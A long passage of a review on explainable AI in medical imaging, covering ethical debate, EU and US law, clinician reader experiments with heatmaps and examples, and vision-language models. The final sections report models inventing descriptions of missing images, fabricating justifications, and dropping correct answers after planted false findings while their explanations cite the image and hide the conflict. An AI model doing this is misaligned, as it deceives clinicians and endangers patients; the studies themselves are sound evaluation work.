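Amann and colleagues also respond to the comparison with aspirin. They agree that doctors often rely on experience without a theory, but do not think this excuses going without an explanation when one is available. Since current methods can reveal at least the main features behind an output, they argue, developers and doctors have a moral duty to use them unless a more important consideration prevents it. They would accept performance alone only where no explanation is possible. Amann and colleagues take for granted that the methods do reveal those features.

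### Whether current methods explain a single decision

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner (who led the study of chest drains) and Andrew Beam rejected that assumption in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. They argued that current explanation methods cannot justify individual decisions and that hospitals should rely on thorough validation instead.

A heatmap highlights part of an image, but the clinician has to work out what the network responded to there. Giorgetti, Contissa and Basile (2025) report in *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* that people do this by intuition and tend to pick out whatever confirms their existing beliefs. A clinician who interprets the map this way can't use it to check those beliefs.

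Ghassemi still sees a use for explanations. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of one of Ghassemi's talks, recommends using them to audit and monitor systems and to catch flaws and biases. An auditor can compare hundreds of maps and test a suspicion by altering the images, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers on COVID-19 films, but a clinician with one map can do neither. The University of Toronto news story *Making AI more 'explainable' in health-care settings may lead to more mistakes* gives Ghassemi's further warning in its title. Testing that warning requires experiments with clinicians.

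Validation has a similar weakness when applied to individual patients. In Oakden-Rayner's own study, a model detected pneumothorax well overall but did much worse on patients without a chest drain. The remedy was to test each group separately, but a researcher had to suspect that the drains mattered before anyone could label them.

Babic and colleagues, who work in law, philosophy and statistics, start from Rudin's point that a second model fitted to a black box can't match it perfectly. The black box still makes the decision, so the second model's explanation may not give the actual reason for the output. Users who accept the explanation feel they understand the black box but don't, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding".

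They add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and that explanations can make it harder to establish who is responsible for a mistake. A modern system may chain several opaque components, so an investigator would have to combine partial accounts, each of which may be wrong.

The argument about approximation applies to LIME but not to a map of CheXNet's patch scores, because those scores are part of the calculation of the output. Ghassemi's objection is different and does apply to the map, which doesn't show which features the network detected in each patch.

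Babic and colleagues suggest letting users test the model themselves, for example by changing an input and seeing how the output changes. They mention a decision aid that a doctor and prospective parents can use together to see how various uncertainties affect the risks and benefits of resuscitating a baby who may be born at the limit of viability. This approach gives people true information because every result is a real output of the model. It is easier to use with a list of measurements than with an X-ray, where a clinician can't simply make a shadow 10% fainter and may not know which change to try.

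They also make an exception for decisions about who gets scarce resources. If a model's estimate of kidney damage determined which patients received dialysis, they would want a model designed to be understandable, even if it were somewhat less accurate, because fairness requires that the rules be known in advance. It is not always clear which decisions fall under this exception. In the Swedish trial, the risk score determined which women's mammograms a second radiologist would read, which also distributed a limited resource.

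### Building the reasons into the model

Rudin and others who build interpretable models agree with most of this criticism of post-hoc explanation but conclude that developers should use models that are interpretable by design. Babic and colleagues object that requiring this would mean giving up deep learning altogether. That overstates the loss, since prototype networks and concept bottlenecks are deep networks with a readable last stage.

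The proposal works only if clinicians can understand the part of the model that matters. In a prototype network, the final sum is readable, but people accepted fewer than half of the resemblances it adds up. Concept models come closer to showing the clinical features behind a prediction, which is what the Toronto clinicians wanted. One intensive care doctor wanted to know the equation and its weights, but added that too much detail would not help. A formula with three kinds of tumour margin would probably satisfy that doctor, provided that each score measures the kind of margin it is named after.

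### Replies and later positions

Several later authors have looked for a position between requiring explanations and dismissing them. Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues (2022), in *Re-focusing explainability in medicine*, see the lack of an agreed definition as a large part of the problem and propose minimum criteria to serve doctors and others involved in care. *To explain or not to explain?* collects the objections to explanations. One is that experts sometimes disagree about the right answer, so nobody can say how detailed an explanation must be to settle a case. Another is that clinicians may mistake a correlation for a cause. A map or ranking shows what influenced the model's output, and a doctor who takes it to describe the disease may treat the wrong thing.

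In 2025, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring answered the charge that an approximation can't give understanding by drawing a comparison with scientific idealisations. The comparison is a weaker answer to Ghassemi's objection about individual decisions.

Johannssen and Chukhrova (2025), in *The crucial role of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in improving health care management*, defend post-hoc explanations against Rudin, arguing that readable models may perform worse or be impossible to build for complex data. They support this with six invented scenarios. In one, hospital staff find that a model recommending brain scans for suspected stroke takes account of childhood asthma, and correct it. In another, explanations show that a waiting list for surgery favours people with urban postcodes.

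Both scenarios describe audits of a whole system, which Ghassemi also recommends. In a third, which is closer to the disputed case, a clinician sees which laboratory values raised one patient's predicted risk of complications after surgery and notices that an outlier or missing data may have distorted the prediction. This is plausible for named measurements, which the clinician can check against the patient's record, but a clinician cannot check pixels this way. The scenarios also include no data on how often clinicians would notice the error.

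Giorgetti and colleagues add an argument from evidence-based medicine. Courts in many countries judge a doctor's conduct partly by whether it followed the scientific evidence, so a doctor needs to check that an AI's recommendation rests on a correct reading of guidelines and studies. This is a good reason for a system that recommends treatments to cite its sources. It has little bearing on an image classifier, which is trained only on labelled pictures and does not use guidelines. The relevant scientific evidence for such a model is the test of its accuracy.

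They also consider letting patients choose between a very accurate system that nobody can explain and a less accurate one that patients can understand. They find this insufficient until the scientific community has validated the systems. A patient can't weigh accuracy against understanding without reliable accuracy figures, so the choice depends on the trials that supporters of validation call for.

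By 2026, the two sides had moved closer on what counts as evidence. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, warns that many explanation methods may add uncertainty to the models they are meant to clarify. Stan and colleagues, who are editors of a collection on explainable AI and support the field, write that accuracy, faithful explanation, user understanding and patient benefit are separate properties that each need their own evidence. This applies to both sides, because an accurate model may not help patients if doctors ignore it or follow it blindly, and a faithful explanation may not help a doctor who has no time to read it.

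### What the law requires

No European or American rule requires a heatmap or similar explanation with each output of an image classifier used by clinicians. The rules mostly require information about the system as a whole.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) treats most AI that is part of a medical device as high-risk. Three of its articles are relevant:

- **Article 13** requires enough transparency for the people using a system to interpret its outputs. Its instructions must describe the system's capabilities and characteristics, including information "relevant to explain its output".
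- **Article 14** requires human oversight. Giorgetti and colleagues argue that nobody can truly oversee a system without some degree of explanation, but the article doesn't specify one.
- **Article 86** gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them. Giorgetti and colleagues point out that it covers the AI's role in the decision and not how the system produced its output. It also leaves out medical devices.

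The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to requiring an account of a single output. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Its preamble mentions a right to an explanation but is not binding. Giorgetti and colleagues consider it unclear what the "meaningful information" must contain. The EU's Court of Justice partly answered this in February 2025, in a case about an automated credit check. It ruled that the company had to explain, in terms the person could understand, how it had actually used their data to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

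That duty applies only to fully automated decisions, so it normally doesn't cover a radiologist who examines the film and decides independently. But in 2023 the same court had held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if someone else relies on it heavily. A hospital whose doctors accept nearly every output might therefore have more to explain than one whose doctors often overrule the system, although both cases were about credit, not medicine.

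The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI. In an early discussion paper, it asked for an appropriate level of transparency about the output and the algorithm but, as Amann and colleagues observe, did not mention explainability. In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. The agencies recommend telling users about a device's purpose, performance and limitations, and about its logic when that information is available.

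The closest American rule to a requirement for explanations is a 2016 law that exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The FDA interprets these conditions in guidance that it revised in January 2026. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so even a good explanation does not exempt an X-ray classifier from FDA regulation.

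## Experiments that gave clinicians AI explanations (2019–2026)

Amann and colleagues expected explanations to help doctors catch a system's mistakes, while Ghassemi warned that they could lead to more mistakes. Experiments can test both claims, but many published ones introduce the AI and its explanation together, so they can't isolate the explanation's effect. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026), 20 physicians predicted outcomes for lung cancer patients, first unaided and then with a model's predictions and a breakdown of the measurements behind them. Their accuracy in predicting whether treatment would control the disease rose from 57% to 65%, but the model's predictions alone might have produced the same gain. The EEG reader study has the same limitation.

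### Reading the same cases three ways

An experimenter needs three conditions to separate the effect of the AI's output from the effect of its explanation. Clinicians read cases without AI, with the AI's output alone, and with the same output plus an explanation. Comparing the first two conditions measures the effect of the output, and comparing the last two measures the effect of adding the explanation. Some of the AI's outputs have to be wrong, or a clinician who agrees with all of them will get a perfect score. The order of the conditions should also vary between clinicians, because they may improve with practice or get tired.

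In an invented example, clinicians have to say whether each of 100 X-rays shows a nodule, and the AI is right about 80 of them.

| | Without AI | AI output alone | Output and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 80 films the AI gets right | 60 | 68 | 75 |
| Correct on the 20 films the AI gets wrong | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| Correct in total | 74 | 79 | 83 |
| Same wrong answer as the AI | 6 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

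The explanation made clinicians agree with the AI more often, whether or not the AI was right. They gained seven correct answers on the films where the AI was right and lost three where it was wrong, so a paper could truthfully report that the explanation improved accuracy. Clinicians made the same mistake as the AI on six films without AI and on twelve with the explanation. The six without AI can't be over-reliance, because the clinicians had not seen its answer.

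Whether the explanation helps overall depends on how accurate the AI is and which errors change. If the same rates held for an AI that was right about only 50 films, the explanation would lower the total from 70 to about 67. It would make no difference to the total if the AI were right about 63% of the time. If the three lost answers are missed cancers and the seven gained ones are harmless shadows that no longer lead to a scan, patients could be worse off despite the higher average.

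### A deliberately biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a bad model. Clinicians reviewed cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot supply the blood with enough oxygen or clear it of carbon dioxide. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. The Hospitalist reports that the participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

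Each clinician saw nine cases. Two had no AI predictions, to establish a baseline, and six had them. For three of those six, the researchers used models they had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The explanation was a heatmap on the chest X-ray. According to Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common in old age.

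Clinicians' baseline accuracy was 73.0%. Ordinary AI predictions raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The heatmaps therefore recovered about 2.3 points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The interval includes zero, so the heatmaps may have given no protection, and even at the upper end more than a third of the loss would remain.

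The widely quoted gain of 4.4 points is from using AI with heatmaps instead of no AI. The heatmaps account for only about 1.5 points of it.

The highlighted bone suggested that the model relied on a shortcut, but each clinician saw only three biased predictions and had little chance to spot a pattern. Jabbour concludes that developers need better explanation tools, but the result is equally consistent with Ghassemi's doubts about explaining individual decisions.

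### Arrows, boxes and typical X-rays

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, again including Ghassemi, used arrows pointing to the abnormality as explanations. The participants were 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have much less training in doing so. Each read eight cases with written findings and a suggested diagnosis, and a random half of the cases also had arrows. Some participants were told that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, but a senior radiologist had prepared all of it, including the arrows.

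The analysis covers six cases, because one patient's film was normal and a technical fault removed the arrows from another. Arrows raised non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, which was statistically significant, and radiologists' accuracy by 3.4 points, which was not. Non-radiologists who saw arrows and advice labelled as AI reached 86.8% accuracy, close to the 88.0% accuracy of radiologists who had no arrows and believed the advice came from a colleague.

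All the advice was correct, however, and Gaube and colleagues counted a diagnosis as accurate whenever the participant agreed with the advice, so the experiment measured how well an arrow persuaded participants to accept it. They chose this design to test an ideal adviser, and they acknowledge that no real adviser is always right. In an earlier experiment with the same X-rays, physicians often failed to reject wrong advice.

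A randomised experiment in 2022 used cases from the same set but included wrong advice. In it, 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right about six and wrong about two. One group saw a box around the region that supposedly led to the advice, similar to a heatmap. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's, similar to the examples in a prototype network. Radiologists had made both kinds of explanation by hand.

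| | Box on the film | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Correct diagnoses overall | 75.7% | 70.7% |
| Seconds spent on right advice | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Seconds spent on wrong advice | 19.6 | 23.5 |

Boxes were clearly better when the advice was right. The small difference on wrong advice could be due to chance, and the experiment had too few such cases to tell. The researchers also measured how quickly physicians agreed with the AI, treating fast agreement as a sign of reliance without checking. Physicians agreed faster when shown boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong.

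One of the biggest gains was for a rib fracture, which 64% of physicians diagnosed correctly with a box on the X-ray, compared with 46% with a typical example from another patient. The box probably helped more because it showed them where to look for a thin crack.

The experiment had no group without AI and no group that received advice without an explanation, so it can compare the two explanations but can't show that either is better than no explanation. Physicians gave the wrong diagnosis in about three quarters of cases with wrong advice, but some of those diagnoses would have been wrong without it.

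### Named features for melanoma

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) used all three conditions. Its model detects signs that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge of a lesion, and diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two. It lists the signs in words and outlines the matching regions on the photograph. The outlines come from Grad-CAM, so this part of the explanation is post-hoc. The model was about as accurate as an ordinary network (81% versus 80% balanced accuracy).

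The 116 clinicians had to tell melanomas from moles. They worked unaided in the first phase, saw the AI's diagnosis in the second, and also saw its explanation in the third.

| | Unaided | AI diagnosis | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| 95% confidence interval | 63.8–68.7% | 70.2–74.3% | 71.0–75.3% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
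| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnosis alone helped considerably. The explanation added 0.9 points, a difference that would occur about one time in three if explanations had no effect. Yet clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12% and their trust in the AI's decisions by 18%.

They also agreed with the AI slightly more often. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose by 4.8 points (interval −1.2 to 10.9). The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the explanations increased over-reliance, though a substantial increase remains possible.

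Chanda and colleagues describe the model's explanations as strongly aligned with those of clinicians. On a scale from 0 (no shared signs) to 1 (identical lists), the average overlap between the model's list and a clinician's was only 0.27. Two clinicians' lists for the same lesion overlapped about as little, at 0.28. A clinician who disagrees with a listed sign therefore can't assume that the model has made an error.

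In the follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues improved the model and showed only the explanation it was most confident about. They asked participants only for a diagnosis, whereas participants in the first study had also rated their confidence and trust. The 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 lesions with the AI's answer, then the same 16 at least two weeks later with explanations added. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant increase. On 16 lesions, this is less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same.

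The changes to the explanation may have made the difference, as Chanda and colleagues suggest. But everyone saw the explanations second, and no group saw the AI's answers alone twice, so practice could account for some of the gain. The team cites evidence that doctors remember medical images poorly, but doctors can get better at a task without remembering particular images.

### What explanations add to the AI's answer

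Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations. They found the studies too varied to combine in a meta-analysis. The median study had ten participants, and the reviewers rated only eight studies at low risk of bias.

Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured decisions, the reviewers class 23 as positive. This figure overstates the case for explanations. One of the 23 is an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heatmap. Most of the improvement came from the prediction, and the heatmap's contribution was not significant.

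The review's 51 studies also leave out some of the largest experiments, including Jabbour's and Chanda's. The reviewers excluded studies with handmade explanations. The review also omits *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw heatmaps reached a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who saw only the AI's output. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 1.1 to 8.3 points.

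The following table compares AI alone with AI plus an explanation. The figures for respiratory failure are the baseline plus the changes that Jabbour and colleagues found.

| Task | Explanation | AI alone | With explanation | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, ordinary model | Heatmap | 75.9% | 77.4% | 1.5 |
| Melanoma, 2024 | Named signs and regions | 72.3% | 73.2% | 0.9 |
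| Melanoma, 2025 | Named signs and regions | 79.9% | 82.7% | 2.8 |
| Brain tumours | Heatmap | 87.7% | 88.5% | 0.8 |
| Lung lesions | Heatmap | 79.1% | 83.8% | 4.7 |

All five differences are positive, so a small average benefit is more likely than none. In each of the three experiments that also included unaided readings, the AI's answer alone added more than the explanation did, with gains of 2.9 to 6.1 points.

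In the lung lesion experiment, heatmaps reduced false alarms but did not help radiologists find more disease. The groups with and without heatmaps both detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the whole difference in balanced accuracy must come from healthy films. Specificity works out at about 68% without heatmaps and 77% with them. One plausible reason is that a radiologist can look at the highlighted spot, see nothing suspicious and dismiss the alarm. When the AI misses a lesion, the heatmap gives the radiologist no such spot to check.

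Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed AI explanations, from a confidence score to a marked tumour with further information. The clinicians were less accurate with the more detailed explanations than with the simplest version of the AI.

### When the AI is wrong

Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations reduce the risk of following bad advice. Two found that they did, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians complied with the AI 86% of the time, although the researchers had included cases that it misclassified. In the study with mixed results, six participants saw prototypes and scores for named attributes, which increased their confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones.

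Din and colleagues also cite a larger experiment from outside their sample, in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numerical attributes. One possible reason comes from an eye-tracking study, in which physicians did not look at explanations any more closely when the AI's advice was unsafe.

*Fool Me Once?* (2024) reports trials of written explanations in which even correct explanations misled people into accepting wrong AI advice.

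The two positive results came from one research group, which had designed the explanations to keep clinicians from automatically agreeing with the AI. In one study, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. In the other, 16 readers compared the patient with similar cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Both studies were small, but their approach differs from a heatmap or a box because a reader given evidence on both sides still has to choose. The typical X-rays in the 2022 experiment always illustrated the AI's diagnosis, which may be why they offered no clear protection.

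Radiologists may also need different explanations for different errors. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) describes interviews with radiologists who used three types of explanation for cancer staging, which combines the size of a tumour with how far it has spread. One type let them check individual lesions for mistakes, but it did not help them judge how the AI had combined the lesions into a stage. They trusted the type closest to clinical reasoning most, but it also took the most mental effort.

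### Confidence, trust and reading time

Explanations raised trust or confidence in 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust, according to Din and colleagues. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (2024) reports that four of seven imaging studies linked explanations to greater trust. The largest of these that it describes was a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan. Physicians who found an AI's results more explainable were more willing to trust it, but people may also call a system explainable because they already like it.

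In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians' trust depended mostly on whether the AI agreed with them, rather than on the quality of its advice. They gave an average trust score of 7.6 when their diagnosis matched the AI's and 4.8 when it didn't. Participants in the pneumothorax study had likewise tended to certify the AI when it agreed with them. Chanda and colleagues also displayed the model's certainty alongside its explanations, but average trust was almost the same for confident predictions (6.95) and uncertain ones (6.96). Clinicians should have trusted the uncertain predictions less.

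Trust and performance can move in opposite directions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports that clinicians trusted an AI with feature-based explanations slightly less (4.62 on average) than the Centor score (4.95), an established checklist for sore throats. The explanations may not have caused the difference, because the AI was new to the clinicians and the checklist was not. In the 2022 X-ray experiment, boxes improved diagnoses when the advice was right, but physicians did not rate them as significantly more useful than typical examples or feel significantly more confident.

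Din and colleagues' study, which presented evidence for and against each diagnosis, found the closest match between trust and good decisions. They report that this approach improved accuracy and brought clinicians' trust closer to the AI's reliability, although only ten clinicians took part. Clinicians can also overestimate their own understanding, as often happened in a study of 27 ophthalmologists.

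Explanations can speed clinicians up or slow them down. Physicians spent about four seconds less on advice explained with a box than on advice explained with a typical example. In the 2025 melanoma study, showing explanations raised dermatologists' average number of eye fixations from 14.2 to 16.7 when they agreed with the AI, and from 19.6 to 22.7 when they disagreed. This suggests they examined the explanations, but when the AI's prediction was wrong, explanations did not significantly change the number of fixations.

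### Why the results differ

Differences between clinicians explain part of the disagreement. Arrows significantly helped the non-radiologists in Gaube's experiment, but in the 2024 melanoma study the clinicians with the most experience of skin microscopy gained most from explanations. Those who rarely used it did worse with explanations than with the AI's diagnosis alone. These findings are compatible if following an arrow required less specialist knowledge than using a list of microscopic signs, which helps only clinicians who can recognise them. The 2025 study found no link with experience, but it measured years in dermatology, not familiarity with the technique.

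In the 2022 experiment, the effect of the boxes also depended on the AI's stated confidence. When the advice was right, boxes helped non-radiologists only if the AI reported high confidence, and radiologists only if it reported low confidence. The researchers suggest that a box shown with high confidence sways people with less expertise, while radiologists are especially sceptical of a typical example shown with low confidence.

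How much any explanation can help depends on how hard the case is. Radiologists in Gaube's experiment were right about most films even without arrows as explanations, so they had little room to improve. The arrows seemed to help them much more on the hardest film.

Handmade explanations probably perform better than those generated by a network. A radiologist placed the arrows and boxes, so they marked the correct spot, at least when the advice was right. A network's heatmap may be blurred or badly placed. Ten radiologists who used such heatmaps to look for prostate tumours on MRI had little trust in them and complained about inaccurate locations. Seven other radiologists had better results on the same kind of scan with interactive explanations based on named concepts. Din and colleagues see this as a sign that the type of explanation matters, although the two studies also differed in design.

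They also conclude that explanations based on examples look more promising than heatmaps. Their main evidence is a randomised study of 118 people that compared two kinds of heatmap with images altered to show what would have changed the AI's answer. The altered images scored higher for understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not medical experts. In the 2022 experiment, which tested physicians' diagnoses, examples helped less than boxes when the advice was right. The two studies used different kinds of example, so neither settles whether examples in general are better.

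Most of these experiments took place on a screen, with no patient waiting and a much higher share of disease than in practice. In the 2025 melanoma study, for example, half of the lesions were cancers. With real patients, clinicians may take more care, or they may have too little time to look at an explanation.

Of the 51 studies Din and colleagues reviewed, they count only four in real or nearly real clinical work. In one, 45 emergency physicians received an AI's readings of chest X-rays with Grad-CAM heatmaps during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the review, this did not change the physicians' diagnoses. In another, diagnoses at three centres were better when explanations were shown in real time during ultrasound scans of the neck arteries. None of the 51 studies measured what happened to patients or followed clinicians long enough to see whether they learned when to distrust the AI.

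## Written explanations and extracted features from large medical image models (2023–2026)

Most experiments with clinicians used marks on an image, example images or lists of signs as explanations. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, can instead write a paragraph about a scan. In LLaVA-Med, an openly available medical model, an image network turns the scan into lists of numbers, and a small connecting layer converts these into the format that a language model uses for words. The language model writes the response one word or word fragment at a time, each a likely continuation given the image, the question and the text so far.

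The same system produces the diagnosis and the explanation, but nothing ensures that the explanation describes how the system reached the diagnosis. After writing "pneumonia", the model is likely to mention cloudiness in the lower right lung whether or not the image network detected any. If the model writes its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning can affect the answer, but so can factors the text doesn't mention.

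### What current models can do with a scan

In September 2025, no major general-purpose model matched radiologists in training on the difficult cases in the benchmark *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025). By November, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro had scored 51%, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for board-certified radiologists (Singh, 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*). In a revised version with 200 cases, models also report their confidence and can answer "I don't know". Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points and the best of 16 models scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

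Specialised models do better on the scans they are built for. RADAR, a vision-language model for abdominal CT scans, had a mean AUC of 0.913 over 146 findings and 0.895 at eight outside centres, according to il Fatto Nisseno's *Salute* (2026). It outperformed 23 of 26 radiologists in a study, Yeni Şafak's *Alibaba open-sources AI model detecting cancer, 150 conditions* reports. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency in Research Study* describes a research protocol under which some radiologists in the United States already edit and sign reports that such models helped draft.

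### Right answers with wrong descriptions

In *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 image-reading model, on 207 multiple-choice questions from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz. They required the model to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and reason step by step to an answer. It answered 81.6% correctly. Physicians scored 77.8% when they couldn't look anything up and 95.2% when they could.

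A physician in the relevant specialty then checked each part of the model's text against the journal's explanation. In 35.5% of the cases the model answered correctly, at least one part of its text was flawed. The image description was flawed most often (27.2%), followed by the reasoning (12.4%) and the medical knowledge (8.9%). In one case, the model counted three CT images where there were two. A second physician rated 34 of the cases, and agreement on the image descriptions was only moderate (kappa 0.47), so the exact percentages are uncertain.

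The physicians judged whether the text was true of the patient, and their judgments are little evidence of whether it was faithful to the model's computation. Stan and colleagues make the same distinction when discussing language models that reason about thyroid ultrasound findings.

Removing the image tests faithfulness more directly. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) selected 175 questions from the same journal that clinicians agreed required the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the images and 37.7% without them, when guessing would give 20%. Much of the advantage over guessing seems to have come from familiar combinations of answer options. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones, GPT-5 fell to 20.0% without images and rose to 90.9% with them. GPT-5 could also make up a justification when asked to explain an answer it had given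 without an image. The older GPT-4o scored 3.4% without images because it often refused to answer, which is safer behaviour in a clinic.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without attaching the images. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. The invented medical findings tended towards disease. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing scans and photographs, its common answers included heart attacks and melanoma. If an image failed to upload in a hospital, a doctor could receive a detailed and alarming report that was not based on any image.

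The same team trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers of a large chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the benchmark, it beat every frontier model tested and outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were comparable to the benchmark's own, and some were indistinguishable. The visual details in those explanations could not have come from the X-rays, so a correct answer or a convincing description doesn't prove that a model used the image.

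Models do use images, which Asadi and colleagues don't dispute. In another test, Gu and colleagues swapped the image for one that made a different option correct, and GPT-5 chose that option 51.7% of the time. In *Performance of multimodal large language models on image‐based surgical anatomy, anatomical pathology*, Lu, Cheng and Gopalan (2026) removed the background information from 208 medical school questions, and ChatGPT-5.1 still answered 75.5% correctly.

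Training can also reduce the invented descriptions. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that extra training cut the rate of unfounded answers about blank or mismatched images from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten base models. The remaining failures involved real images of the right kind but from the wrong source, such as another patient's scan. The training also made the models sometimes decline to answer questions about valid images.

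### Planting a false finding

A model with the right scan may still base its answer on something else, such as a colleague's note. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, tested four of Anthropic's Claude models in August 2026 on 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. After a model answered, the researchers introduced a false finding, either through an image analysis tool that the model could call or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist, and asked again.

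| Model | Correct at first | Gave up the correct answer after the tool's finding | Gave it up after the radiologist's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 | 10 |

In seven of its 15 cases, Sonnet 5 never called the tool and so never received the false finding, which partly explains its apparent resistance to the tool. The two conditions differed in format as well as in the stated source, so the experiment can't show that the word "radiologist" caused the difference.

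Deferring to a radiologist may be reasonable, but the models' explanations rarely disclosed the conflict behind their changed answers. Roy and colleagues examined eleven combinations of model and condition in which models had given up correct answers. In ten of them, no explanation mentioned a conflict with the new finding, and in the other, 2 of 13 explanations did. Most explanations cited the image as the basis for the wrong answer. Opus 5 had first described a patient's diaphragm as normally domed, with no flattening. After the false finding, it reported that the normal dome was gone, in agreement with the radiologist. A clinician who read only the second description would not know that the model had earlier described the same image the opposite way.

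The study is small, and one of the four tested models, Sonnet 5, labelled all the explanations, including its own, with no human checking the labels. But earlier work suggests a similar conclusion. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal and Mahanta, 2026) describes an experiment by Moll and colleagues that added fake radiologist opinions, leaked answers or boxes to chest X-ray questions. Written cues changed the explanations more than visual cues did, and accuracy was a poor indicator of explanation quality.

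Getting models to mention an influence in their explanations doesn't necessarily make them resist it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on pictures of coloured shapes. They took 50 pictures that the model had got right and added marks endorsing a wrong answer. The model followed the marks in 44 cases and didn't mention them in 40 of those. When the researchers added a written hint for the same wrong answer, the model made the error in 49 cases, but only six of its explanations mentioned neither cue. Counting only how often the explanations mentioned a cue would suggest that the model had improved. Of the 49 explanations, 35 mentioned only the written hint, so most still left out the marks on the image.

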